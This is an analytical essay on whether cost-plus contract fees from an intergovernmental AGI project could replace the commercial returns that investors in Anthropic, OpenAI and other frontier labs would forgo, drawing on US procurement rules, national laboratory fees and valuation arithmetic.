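# Could contract fees compensate frontier AI labs' investors for the commercial returns they would give up?

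## What a contracted lab would be paid and what its investors own

A joint project here means a publicly funded project, run by several governments, that develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and owns the results. Governments could hire their own researchers for it, absorb existing AI companies, or contract with a private company to do the development work. A private company that does this work under contract and keeps its own shareholders is called a contracted lab.

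Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Suppose a group of governments asks the company to build the joint project's models and offers to repay its costs plus a few percent, roughly what government contractors usually earn. Anthropic's shareholders own a claim on the future profits of a commercial business. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, put the company's worth at around $1.1 trillion the day after trading began. Could a fee of a few percent of costs make up for what those shareholders would lose if the company took the job?

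### A worked design

The philosopher William MacAskill described such an arrangement in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. As founding members, the United States and eight allies would invest in the project, vote in proportion to their stakes (52% for the United States) and share its profits.

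The project would contract out development to one or more companies, and MacAskill gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Choosing the lab would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members, so the US government could not make the choice alone. The project would own everything the lab produced under the contract, including the models. A later vote by the same majority could transfer the intellectual property, and the right to sell products made with it, to a private company, but the lab's investors could hardly count on that.

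Member countries would also ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty in the note's appendix makes an exception for a training run above 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) if the project approves it and can verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. For a commercial lab, this rule probably matters more than the one on ownership. A company that gave up all rights to the project's models could live with the loss if it kept training its own. Under the ban, it could still sell its existing models, but they would become outdated, and it would need permission to replace them.

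MacAskill proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to attract companies to the work. He would also let companies buy non-voting shares in the project. His note sets no fee for the contractor and gives no formula for calculating one. He describes the note as unfinished and says its specifics are almost certainly wrong.

The design is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, covers its history. Intelsat owned the network, and COMSAT, a private American company with public shareholders, managed it and hired other firms, by competition, to develop the technology. COMSAT's first share sale raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money, and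 buyers asked for more shares than were on offer.

COMSAT shows that private investors will put money into a company that serves an intergovernmental project. But Congress set COMSAT's mandate in 1962, before the public bought any shares, and those buyers gave up no earlier business to take part. Anthropic's shareholders bought into a commercial company and would have to agree to change what it does.

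### Cost, fee and the value of a share

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays a fee plus the contractor's allowable costs, which are the salaries, rent, computing and other expenses that the contract accepts. Reimbursement only replaces money the contractor has spent, so any gain for investors comes from the fee.

The lab's fee is a share of the contract's fee-bearing cost, which can be much smaller than the project's total spending. MacAskill's project has its own datacentres, and its members can contribute in kind. If governments buy the chips themselves, the lab may earn no fee on that spending because it never passes through the lab's accounts.

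A contractor with thin profit margins can still be a good business if its owners have little capital at stake. In an invented example, a lab does $10 billion of fee-bearing work in a year and earns a 5% fee, or $500 million. Its profit margin, which is profit as a share of revenue, is $500 million out of $10.5 billion, or a little under 5%. Its return on invested capital is the same profit as a share of the money its owners have tied up in the work. If the government supplies the computers and pays its bills promptly, that may be only $1 billion, which makes the return 50% a year.

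Shareholders in a leading AI company would compare the fee with the company's valuation. A share is a fraction of ownership, with a claim to the same fraction of the company's future profits. The valuation is the price of one share times the number of shares, and that price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, regardless of what it has spent so far. If the lab in the example is valued at $50 billion, the $500 million fee is a high return on the capital in the contract but only a 1% return on what the owners could get by selling.

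Whether 1% is enough depends on the required return, the yearly return that investors demand for holding an asset of a given risk. The required return also lets investors convert future money into money today. At 10%, a payment of $110 a year from now is worth $100 today, because $100 invested at that rate grows to $110. Today's equivalent of a future payment is its present value. A payment of $10 a year for ever, at a required return of 10%, has a present value of $100: anyone with $100 invested at 10% could take out $10 every year and never touch the original sum. For a level payment without end, the rule is

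present value = yearly payment ÷ required return

Small changes in the terms can greatly change what the payments are worth. If the $10 payments stop after ten years, they are worth about $61. If they continue forever and grow by 5% a year, they are worth $200, because the first payment is divided by the required return minus the growth rate. Payments that stay at $10 forever are also worth $200 if investors consider them safe enough to accept a 5% return.

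Governments tend to pay their contractors more reliably than customers buy AI products, so investors should accept a lower return on fee income than on commercial profit. But contracts end, and a fee set as a percentage of cost grows only as fast as spending does, while the share price of a young AI company already includes many years of expected growth.

### The participation condition

The outside option is what a lab's investors would get if the lab refused the contract. Investors who care only about money will accept when the contract, plus whatever business the lab keeps, is worth at least that much. This is the participation condition. With every term as a present value,

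C + K ≥ O

where C is everything the joint project pays above cost, K is the business that the lab keeps, and O is the outside option. Say that a lab would be worth $100 billion if it refused, and that the business it could keep under the contract is worth $40 billion. The contract then has to supply the other $60 billion. At a required return of 10%, that takes $6 billion a year, for ever. The missing $60 billion is the present value of the forgone return, the profit that investors would have expected from commercial work that the contract rules out.

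Today's share price may be a poor measure of O, because refusing the contract may not leave the lab as it was. If member countries ban outside training whoever wins the contract, a lab that refuses would still lose its next generation of models, and its investors would be comparing the offer with a damaged business.

A government might also compel the lab to sign. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the United States alone and points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires. The act also gives the president power over the distribution of essential supplies. The government might effectively ban training, without nationalising any company, by taking up the necessary computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is contested whether this is feasible,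 especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Where the state can compel a lab to sign, the participation condition no longer predicts whether the lab will sign, though it still measures how much the shareholders have lost.

A payment can be large enough for investors to accept and still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a project offers a lab either a fixed annual sum or a single prize for delivering a model by a certain date. If investors value the two offers equally, either both meet the participation condition or neither does. But with the prize, each month the lab spends on further safety tests puts the payment at risk. MacAskill wants a joint project largely because it could slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. A generous prize for speed would persuade investors to accept the contract but discourage the lab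 from pausing. A small flat fee might avoid that pressure but be too low for investors to accept.

Commercial profit can tempt a lab to cut corners, but it can also give the lab a reason to be careful. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about such a project, partly because it now seems more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If he is right, a contract that replaces the lab's commercial income also removes a reason for it to be careful, and the payment would have to provide another.

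### Who the investors are

The forgone returns would fall on investors with quite different stakes. Anthropic's include the members of the public and the funds that bought shares at $83 in the flotation, along with more than 400 venture investors, none of which, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, owns more than 5%. One of them, Lightspeed Venture Partners, led a funding round in March 2025 that valued the company at $61.5 billion. Lightspeed could lose most of its gain and still come out ahead, but the same fall in the share price would leave those who bought at $83 with real losses to complain about. The participation condition does not depend on this difference, because both groups can sell at the same price today and should weigh the offer against that price.

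Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are cloud companies. Before its flotation, Anthropic projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). At the share price a day after trading began, the two stakes together were worth about $316 billion. A contract caps Google's stake at 15%, according to court documents described by Fortune (2026).

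These companies also earn money from Anthropic apart from their shares. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Cloud marketplaces, which keep a fee on each sale, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A contract that shrank Anthropic's commercial sales would reduce those fees, and a payment to Anthropic's shareholders would not automatically replace them. If the joint project hired Anthropic and banned training elsewhere, Google would receive part of the contract fee through its shares in Anthropic, but its own lab would be banned from training.

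Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees also had about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price (here $2.91 on average), and over 1.1 billion in other forms of equity. Together these were worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price, at a company with around 5,300 employees. Disappointing employees would hurt a joint project more than disappointing any other investors, because employees do the work and can resign. The seven cofounders hold roughly another $142 billion and have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding.

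At Anthropic, the right to profits is separate from the power to decide on the contract. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the American public, strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes. A company that the cofounders control has 50.1% of the shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Trustees with no financial interest choose the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. The people deciding on the governments' offer could therefore give some weight to considerations that C + K ≥ O leaves out.

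One of OpenAI's main owners is a charity. When the company restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation will also receive significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would be unlikely if the company earned only modest fees. Before the restructuring, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, and profit above 100 times their original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. The caps are gone, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, so investors now have more to give up.

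Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no outside shareholders of its own, so there is no share price from which to estimate what the lab would be worth without a government contract. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists the cost of developing its general AI models among the group's central expenses, separately from the results of its search, advertising and cloud businesses. But Alphabet's annual report for 2025 describes frontier models as serving those businesses. Governments that wanted to hire Google DeepMind would have to bargain with Alphabet, and both sides would need to estimate how much of these businesses' profit depends on having the lab's next model.

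## How large government contract fees are

An American agency could hire the lab for the joint project under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, a common arrangement in which the agency reimburses the lab's costs and pays a fee that the two sides agree on in dollars before work starts. For civilian agencies, the U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* (2011) caps this fee at 10% of the contract's estimated cost, or 15% for experimental, developmental or research work. A parallel statute sets the same limits for defence. Building a frontier model would presumably qualify for the 15% cap, while running finished models for government offices might fall under the 10% cap.

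The ceiling applies to the cost the two sides expect when they sign. Suppose they expect $2 billion and agree on a 10% fee, or $200 million. If the work ends up costing $2.5 billion, the government repays the $2.5 billion but the fee stays at $200 million, now 8% of cost. If the lab finishes for $1.6 billion, it still collects $200 million, which is 12.5%. Congress bans fees set as a percentage of whatever the contractor spends, because they reward overspending. With a 10% fee of that kind, the lab would have earned an extra $50 million by going $500 million over the expected cost.

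A fixed fee can still grow if the government orders more work. If the added work is small and similar to the original, the government's contracting officer may reuse the original fee percentage. The Department of Energy's *915.404-4000 Profit* calls for a detailed new analysis when the added work is substantially different or very large. An AI project's computing budget might triple from one training run to the next, so a lab's income under such a contract would depend heavily on these later negotiations.

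In 2025 the American government began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main rulebook for purchasing. The interim version, published as the Department of Energy's *Part 15* (2026), keeps the 10% and 15% ceilings. Officials could not have raised them, because they are set by statute. Virtually all agencies already work from interim versions of the new text, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* by the law firm Wiley (2026). The government formally proposed the new parts on pricing and contract types on September 18, 2026, but gave no date for the final rules.

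The interim rewrite did remove two statements that a lab might have cited in fee negotiations. The older text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.404-4 Profit* (2026), says it is in the government's interest to offer rewards large enough to attract the most capable companies. It also warns against extremely low profits and against automatically applying a predetermined percentage.

Before bargaining begins, the contracting officer sets a target fee below the ceiling, using six factors that both versions of the regulation share. Some would favour an AI lab, since work that needs a high degree of professional skill merits more profit, and technology that the company developed earlier without government help may too. Cost risk would count against a lab, because a contractor whose costs the government repays carries very little. The other factors are the contractor's capital investment,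 its record of controlling costs, and its support for social programmes such as contracts for small businesses.

An official following the six factors would consider how hard and risky the work is, but would have no standard way to allow for the profit the lab could have made elsewhere. Agencies may add their own factors, so an official could in principle take that profit into account, but the fee still could not exceed the ceiling.

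### Contracts without a ceiling

The 10% and 15% limits apply only to fixed fees. Under a cost-plus-award-fee contract, the government repays costs, pays a small guaranteed fee or none, and adds an award that depends on how officials grade the work. The Department of Energy's *915.404-4900 Special considerations for cost-plus-award-fee contracts* normally limits the guaranteed fee plus the award to 150% of the equivalent fixed fee if half of that fixed fee is guaranteed, and to 200% if none is. A lab that could have had a fixed fee of $200 million could compete for up to $400 million with no guarantee, but it would earn no fee if its grade were bad enough. The department has separate rules for contracts to run its national laboratories.

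A fixed-price contract has no fee. The lab agrees to do a job for a set price and keeps whatever it does not spend. If it charges $2 billion and spends $1.4 billion, its profit is 43% of cost. The interim rules forbid officials to reopen the price solely because the profit was higher than forecast. If the lab spends $2.6 billion, it loses $600 million. When there is no competing bidder, officials will usually examine the expected costs before they agree to a price, so a lab could not openly plan for a 43% profit and would have to earn it by doing the work for less than they expected.

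An executive order of April 2026 made fixed prices the default for federal contracts, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026). Most other contracts now need a written justification approved by the head of the agency if they are worth $100 million or more at the Defense Department, or $10 million or more at most civilian agencies. Research and development is exempt, so an agency could still hire an AI lab on a cost-reimbursement basis. A fixed price would suit a training run of known size better than an open-ended instruction to build a safe and highly capable system, because nobody can predict what building such a system will take.

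Under the *FAR Overhaul*'s rewritten rules on contract types, agencies must also pay fixed prices for commercial products and services. They cannot require the seller to certify its costs, and they normally judge the price against what other customers pay. A government office that subscribes to an existing AI model therefore pays close to the market rate, including any profit for the lab. The joint project would have trouble using this route for its main contract because it wants new models, built to order, that it will own, and no commercial customer buys those.

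The most flexible U.S. government contract is the "other transaction" agreement, which Congress allows certain agencies, including the Defense Department, to make outside the normal purchasing rules. The department uses these agreements for research and prototypes, often with companies that do not want to adopt government accounting. The fee ceilings do not apply, so the parties can negotiate a fixed payment, milestone payments, or a division of costs. Officials must still justify their spending, and a lab would have to persuade them that an unusually large payment was worthwhile.

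A joint project with its own legal personality, as Intelsat had, might not be bound by American purchasing law, and its members could write their own rules in the founding treaty. If a US agency placed the contract on behalf of the other governments, whether the 15% ceiling applied would depend on the contract type. Either way, the legislators who had to approve the money would probably know what other contractors earn, and a fee of 50% or 100% of cost would need a public defence even if it were legal.

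### Buying chips and renting computing

A 10% fee on a $10 billion AI project could be $200 million rather than $1 billion, because much of the budget goes on computing equipment. Before calculating the target fee, the contracting officer must subtract the purchase price of any equipment that the contractor buys for the government and charges directly to the contract.

Suppose the lab spends $10 billion in a year, with $8 billion going to chips and servers that the government will own and $2 billion to salaries, electricity and everything else. The contracting officer subtracts the $8 billion before calculating the fee, so a 10% target yields $200 million, or 2% of total spending.

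This subtraction affects only the target. The statutory ceiling is 15% of the contract's estimated cost, including equipment, so a contract estimated to cost $10 billion could carry a fee of up to $1.5 billion. The officer could legally agree to several times the $200 million target that the normal method produces, but would have to explain why the lab deserved it.

If the lab instead rents the same computing from a cloud company for $8 billion, the rule on purchased equipment does not exclude the bill, because rent is a payment for a service. The fee-bearing cost is then the full $10 billion, and the same 10% target gives a fee of $1 billion. The table compares these two arrangements with a third, in which the governments supply the computing themselves and the lab never handles the money.

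| Who pays for the computing | Cost passing through the lab | Fee-bearing cost for the target | Fee at 10% | Ceiling at 15% of estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab buys chips for the government | $10 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| Lab rents computing as a service | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Governments supply the computing | $2 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | $300 million |

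The lab would struggle to collect a $1 billion fee if it rented its computing power. Under the regulation, officials are supposed to base the profit on bought-in items on the managerial and technical effort needed to obtain them, and placing one large order with a cloud company takes little of either. If the contracting officer allowed 2% on the rental and 10% on the other costs, the fee would be $360 million.

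The officer might also ask why the government should rent through the lab instead of directly from the cloud company. Under the interim rules, when a bidder plans to subcontract more than 70% of the work by cost, the officer must consider hiring the subcontractors directly and must justify the final choice in writing. Renting would take up 80% of this contract. If the government signed its own agreement with the cloud company, the third row of the table would apply to the lab.

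The cloud company would earn its ordinary profit as part of the $8 billion rental price. This could matter a great deal to Alphabet. Under the interim rules, a subcontract can include a commercial service that one division of a company sells to another, so Google DeepMind might rent its computing from Google Cloud at a commercial price. Part of what the government recorded as the lab's cost would then be profit for the lab's owner. Amazon and Google could similarly profit by renting computing to Anthropic for the contract, but Anthropic's other shareholders would get none of that profit.

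### What contractors are paid

The closest existing comparison may be Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. The US government owns the site and its equipment, and a private company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, runs the laboratory under contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversees the weapons laboratories. Its *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) describes El Capitan, which is among the government-owned equipment, as the most powerful supercomputer in the world.

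For the year to September 2025, the NNSA rated the work of Livermore's contractor as excellent and paid it 91% of the available award fee. The contractor received about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million, according to *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us*, by the local campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs. Livermore spends around $3 billion a year, so the fee was roughly 1.5% of cost. At the same rate, a lab running a $10 billion AI project would earn about $150 million.

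Fees are smaller at smaller laboratories. The company that runs Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina earned $5,712,023 of a possible $6,076,620 in the 2025 fiscal year, or 94%, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 25 Award Fee Determination Scorecard*. Its good ratings also made it eligible for a one-year contract extension. Robbins (2024) reported in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* that Triad National Security, the contractor at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, received a rating of 91%.

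These contractors received nearly all the fees available to them, so a company bidding to run a laboratory can reasonably plan on about nine tenths of the maximum. But the bidders differ greatly from the owners of a frontier AI lab. Triad's members are two university systems and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, and the University of California is also a partner at Livermore. None of them had to close a commercial business to take over a government laboratory. Some contractors have worked for even less, including those that accepted a fee of one dollar during the Manhattan Project.

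Ordinary defence companies earn more. Before the rewrite, the Defense Department's guidelines for setting a fee target gave about 5.5% of cost for a typical cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The normal figure could rise to about 9.5% for work that required significant technical innovation, and a contractor that used its own facilities could receive a further allowance.

Britain publishes a single starting profit rate for defence contracts that it awards without competition. The rate is 9.10% of cost for contracts signed from April 2026, up from 8.56% the year before, according to the *2026/27 baseline profit rate* (2026) from the Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO), the independent body that recommends the rate. A contractor with £100 million of allowable cost would start with a profit of £9.1 million, or about 8.3% of the price the government pays.

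The British rate also gives some idea of what comparable companies earn. The SSRO's *Key Questions and Answers* (2026) explains that the regulator takes companies whose work resembles the activities in defence contracts, finds their median profit as a percentage of cost, and averages the results for the last three years. Later steps adjust the rate for the particular contract. If this method were used for an AI lab, it would be hard to choose the comparison companies, because engineering and defence firms would give a figure close to 9%, while successful software companies could give a much higher one.

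### Why a low margin can still be a good return

The companies that run government laboratories accept fees of 1% or 2% of cost partly because they put little of their own money into the work. If the governments supply a contracted lab's chips and buildings, its main investment is working capital, the money it has spent on wages and other bills that the governments have not yet repaid.

The lab in the third row of the table has yearly costs of $2 billion. If the government repays each bill after six weeks, the lab has six weeks of costs, or about $230 million, tied up at any time. A 10% fee of $200 million is then a yearly return of 87% on that money before tax. Even a fee of 1.5%, like Livermore's, would bring in $30 million, a return of 13%. If the government took six months to pay, however, the lab would have $1 billion tied up, and the 1.5% fee would yield only 3%.

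The lab could earn a larger fee by supplying the chips itself, but that would probably be a worse investment. If it spent $8 billion of its own money on equipment and charged the government $1.6 billion a year for five years to use it, the contract's yearly cost would rise from $2 billion to $3.6 billion. The 15% ceiling on the fee would rise from $300 million to $540 million.

The lab could therefore gain at most $240 million a year in extra fee. Its investment starts at $8 billion and falls to zero as the government pays for the equipment, so it has about $4 billion tied up on average, and the extra fee is a 6% return on that amount. The government may also pay interest on this money, called "facilities capital cost of money", at a rate set by the Treasury. At the Department of Energy, this interest counts towards the cost used to calculate the fee ceiling, which would raise the maximum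 fee slightly. In exchange, the lab would risk the project ending early and leaving it with chips that had lost much of their value.

The British system also accounts for capital separately from the basic profit rate. The SSRO publishes capital servicing rates, which averaged 4.49% for 2026/27, to help calculate the extra amount a company should receive for money tied up in a contract. These rates are closer to borrowing costs than to the returns investors in a young AI company hope for. Under either country's rules, a lab's owners would generally do better if the governments bought the computers.

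Defence companies in the United States appear to have done well under similar conditions. In a large 2023 study of contract finance, its first in decades, the Defense Department concluded that the industry was financially healthy overall and had become healthier over time. It found that large contractors generated much more cash than they needed for operations and investment. Small businesses and subcontractors benefited less, because the government's favourable payment terms often did not reach them. Spare cash is only indirect evidence about returns on capital, but it is what one would expect of companies that earn modest margins while the government finances much of their work.

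A contracted lab could report a high return on capital for the same reason, and its shareholders might still object. The calculation counts the money tied up in unpaid bills but leaves out most of what shareholders have already paid for: years of experiments, the software for training models, and a staff that knows how to use it. Companies generally record such spending as an expense in the year they make it, so little of it appears on the balance sheet as capital. The regulation lets an official reward earlier development that the company funded itself, but only with a somewhat higher percentage of the new contract's cost. If the lab spent $20 billion learning to build frontier models and then takes on $2 billion a year of contract work, the 15% ceiling limits its fee to $300 million a year, or 1.5% of what it spent.

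## What investors would give up, and the fee needed to replace it

In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $380 billion, and in May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research vendor Sacra. The company went public six months later. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another 313 million at the same price. The company received about $117.6 billion from these two sales, before expenses.

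The share price ended its first day of trading at about $97 and fell as low as $73.85 the following week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that by December 4 it was 45% above the offer price, or about $120.

Published figures for Anthropic's total value also depend on which shares the writer counts. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put the company at $1.57 trillion on December 3, with the shares at $118.86, which implies about 13 billion shares. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, gives $1.6 trillion at a price of $88.91, which implies 18 billion. Dina's valuation is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares that people could get through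 options and other rights. On that count, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on December 4.

The fully diluted count suits a comparison with contract fees because employees with options would also lose money if the company gave up its commercial business. The calculations below use $1.75 trillion, the fully diluted value at the end of the first day of trading. It lies between the two December figures.

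OpenAI has no public share price. It is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a target it has already reduced, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Forlini reports that the company is struggling to complete the $20 billion round, so $1.25 trillion may be more than investors will pay. In November its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what its managers had expected. Its operating loss for the last quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

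SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, was worth $1.77 trillion when it went public in June, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. In late November, Dina listed it among the six American companies still worth more than Anthropic. But SpaceX's shareholders also own a rocket and satellite business, which a contract with xAI would not have to affect. Governments that wanted to hire xAI would face the same difficulty as with Google DeepMind, because neither lab has its own share price.

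### What early and late investors paid

Anthropic's shareholders paid very different prices for the same claim on its profits. A valuation of $1.75 trillion is 28 times the company's valuation in March 2025, almost ten times the $183 billion of September 2025, and 1.8 times that of May 2026. The gain on each share is smaller than these multiples suggest, because every round created new shares and added the buyers' cash to the company's value. Early investors' gains are still very large. Dina reports that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, held about $25 billion of stock at the offer price and was set to make more than ten times its money. Many hedge funds paid $111.50 a share when trading opened and had lost a third of that at the low point a week later.

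Governments could cheaply repay what investors originally put in, but no shareholder who could sell in the market would voluntarily accept a refund. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the flotation and still had $131 billion on hand. The flotation brings the total raised to about $259 billion, and most of the refund could come from the company's own cash. But the shares are worth $1.75 trillion, nearly seven times the amount raised.

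### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about 47% more than in the previous quarter and about twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. Nolan (2026) reports these figures from the amended prospectus in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

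Two unusual expenses account for Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. According to the prospectus, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, they were $5.0 billion for computing that the company rented at short notice, at well above its long-term rates, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. The quarterly accounts are unaudited.

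Sacra reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of the year. It also reports a net loss of $104 billion, but this is a poor measure of the business's performance. About $94 billion of it reflects the rising value of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. When Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the right to receive them, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company.

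At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. The flotation and the sale to technology companies bring that to roughly $250 billion, before deducting expenses and anything the company has spent since. But it has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months of the end of September, while about half the total is due before 2031 and almost all the rest by 2045.

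A company with an operating loss and $250 billion in the bank is worth $1.75 trillion only because investors expect very large profits later. Contract fees would have to replace those profits.

### What investors expect

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion three weeks before the flotation. According to a Chinese news story, 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), his main assumptions are that revenue reaches about $1 trillion a year by 2036, the company keeps 27.5% of it as operating profit, and investors require a 9.74% return. Those assumptions imply an operating profit of about $275 billion in 2036. His range for revenue that year is $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

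A required return just under 10% is not especially high for a company with these risks. In his own post, Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, points out that five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, that nobody knows whether businesses will cut their AI spending in a recession, and that the company's debt is rated BB+, one step below investment grade. (The post also puts the operating loss for the first half of 2026 at over $8 billion. Damodaran subtracted only the largest non-cash charge from the net loss, and the prospectus figure is $693 million.)

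Other analysts use somewhat higher rates. Chan Ahn, whose estimates appear on the investing site Webull, calculates that a $2 trillion valuation requires about $725 billion of revenue in 2036 if investors want 10% a year, or about $950 billion if they want 13%.

Private investors have hoped for far more than this. In January 2026 the investment firm Coatue projected that Anthropic would be worth $1.995 trillion in 2030 (Newcomer, 2026, *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*). On that projection, an investor who bought at a $380 billion valuation the following month would gain about 40% a year, ignoring the effect of new shares. But that is the return if the plan works. Investors in young companies aim for such gains because many of the companies fail, and the average return they need across successes and failures is much lower. By December 2026, Anthropic's fully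 diluted valuation had already passed Coatue's projection for 2030, so anyone buying now needs a new reason to expect growth.

For shares that trade every day, a 10% annual return is therefore a reasonable central figure, with 13% as a cautious alternative. If Anthropic pays no dividends, a 10% return means shareholders expect their $1.75 trillion to become about $4.5 trillion in ten years.

In *Chasing New Frontiers*, a report for the investment research company Morningstar, Khan (2026) expects Anthropic to earn more than its cost of capital for the next ten years. This excess profit explains how a company that has raised about $259 billion can be worth $1.75 trillion. A contract fee can easily cover the cost of the capital a lab ties up in government work, but the excess profit is much harder to replace, because the lab would have earned it from customers who paid far more than cost.

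### The fee that would replace the valuation

Turning round the present-value rule for a level payment gives the fee that would replace a given value:

yearly fee = value to replace × required return

For Anthropic, the fee would be $1.75 trillion × 10%, or $175 billion a year. Nvidia's operating profit after tax over the past year was $184 billion and Apple's was $136 billion, according to figures in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026). Governments would have to pay Anthropic, on top of its costs, almost as much as Nvidia makes in profit from all its customers.

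A fee of $175 billion a year, at 5% of cost, would also require $3.5 trillion of fee-bearing costs every year. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) puts world economic output at $120 trillion, so the project would take up about 3% of it. The required costs would be $1.75 trillion a year at the 10% ceiling on most American fixed fees, and nearly $1.2 trillion at the 15% ceiling for research.

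If the joint project had $100 billion of fee-bearing costs each year, which is more than Anthropic now spends, a 5% fee would bring the lab $5 billion a year. At a required return of 10%, that income would be worth $50 billion. That is about 3% of Anthropic's valuation, or 4% of the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking.

Anthropic's current costs give a more realistic starting point. Excluding the donation charges, its operating expenses in the third quarter were about $15.5 billion, or $62 billion a year at that rate. If the joint project took over the company's whole operation at its present size and paid a fee of 5% of those expenses, investors would receive $3.1 billion a year, a stream of payments worth $31 billion. More than half of the expenses are for computing and infrastructure. If governments supplied those, the remaining expenses would be about $23 billion a year and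 the fees would be worth $11 billion, well under 1% of the valuation.

Corporation tax widens the gap, because a share price reflects profit after tax, while the lab would have to pay tax on its fee. At the US federal rate of 21%, the lab would need about $222 billion before tax to leave $175 billion for shareholders. The calculations here ignore this tax, which makes the contract look better than it is.

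### Larger projects and growing fees

Assuming that the fee stays at $5 billion forever may be too pessimistic, since AI budgets have been growing quickly. If the fee instead starts at $5 billion and grows 5% a year forever, it is worth $100 billion, and the first-year fee needed to replace $1.75 trillion falls from $175 billion to $87.5 billion. Governments would have to accept a budget that also grows forever and is more than two and a half times its original size after twenty years.

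Faster growth for a limited time would increase the value of the fees more. Suppose the project's yearly cost starts at $100 billion, rises by 30% a year to about $1.06 trillion in the tenth year, and then stays there. A 5% fee on each year's cost would be worth about $312 billion, or 18% of the valuation. Two thirds of that value comes from payments after the tenth year, when the project may no longer exist.

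If the contract lasts only ten years, a constant fee of $5 billion a year is worth about $31 billion instead of $50 billion, and the fee needed to replace the valuation rises to $285 billion a year. An international project meant to get the world through a dangerous period might well end even sooner, so its members could hardly promise the lab's shareholders a permanent fee.

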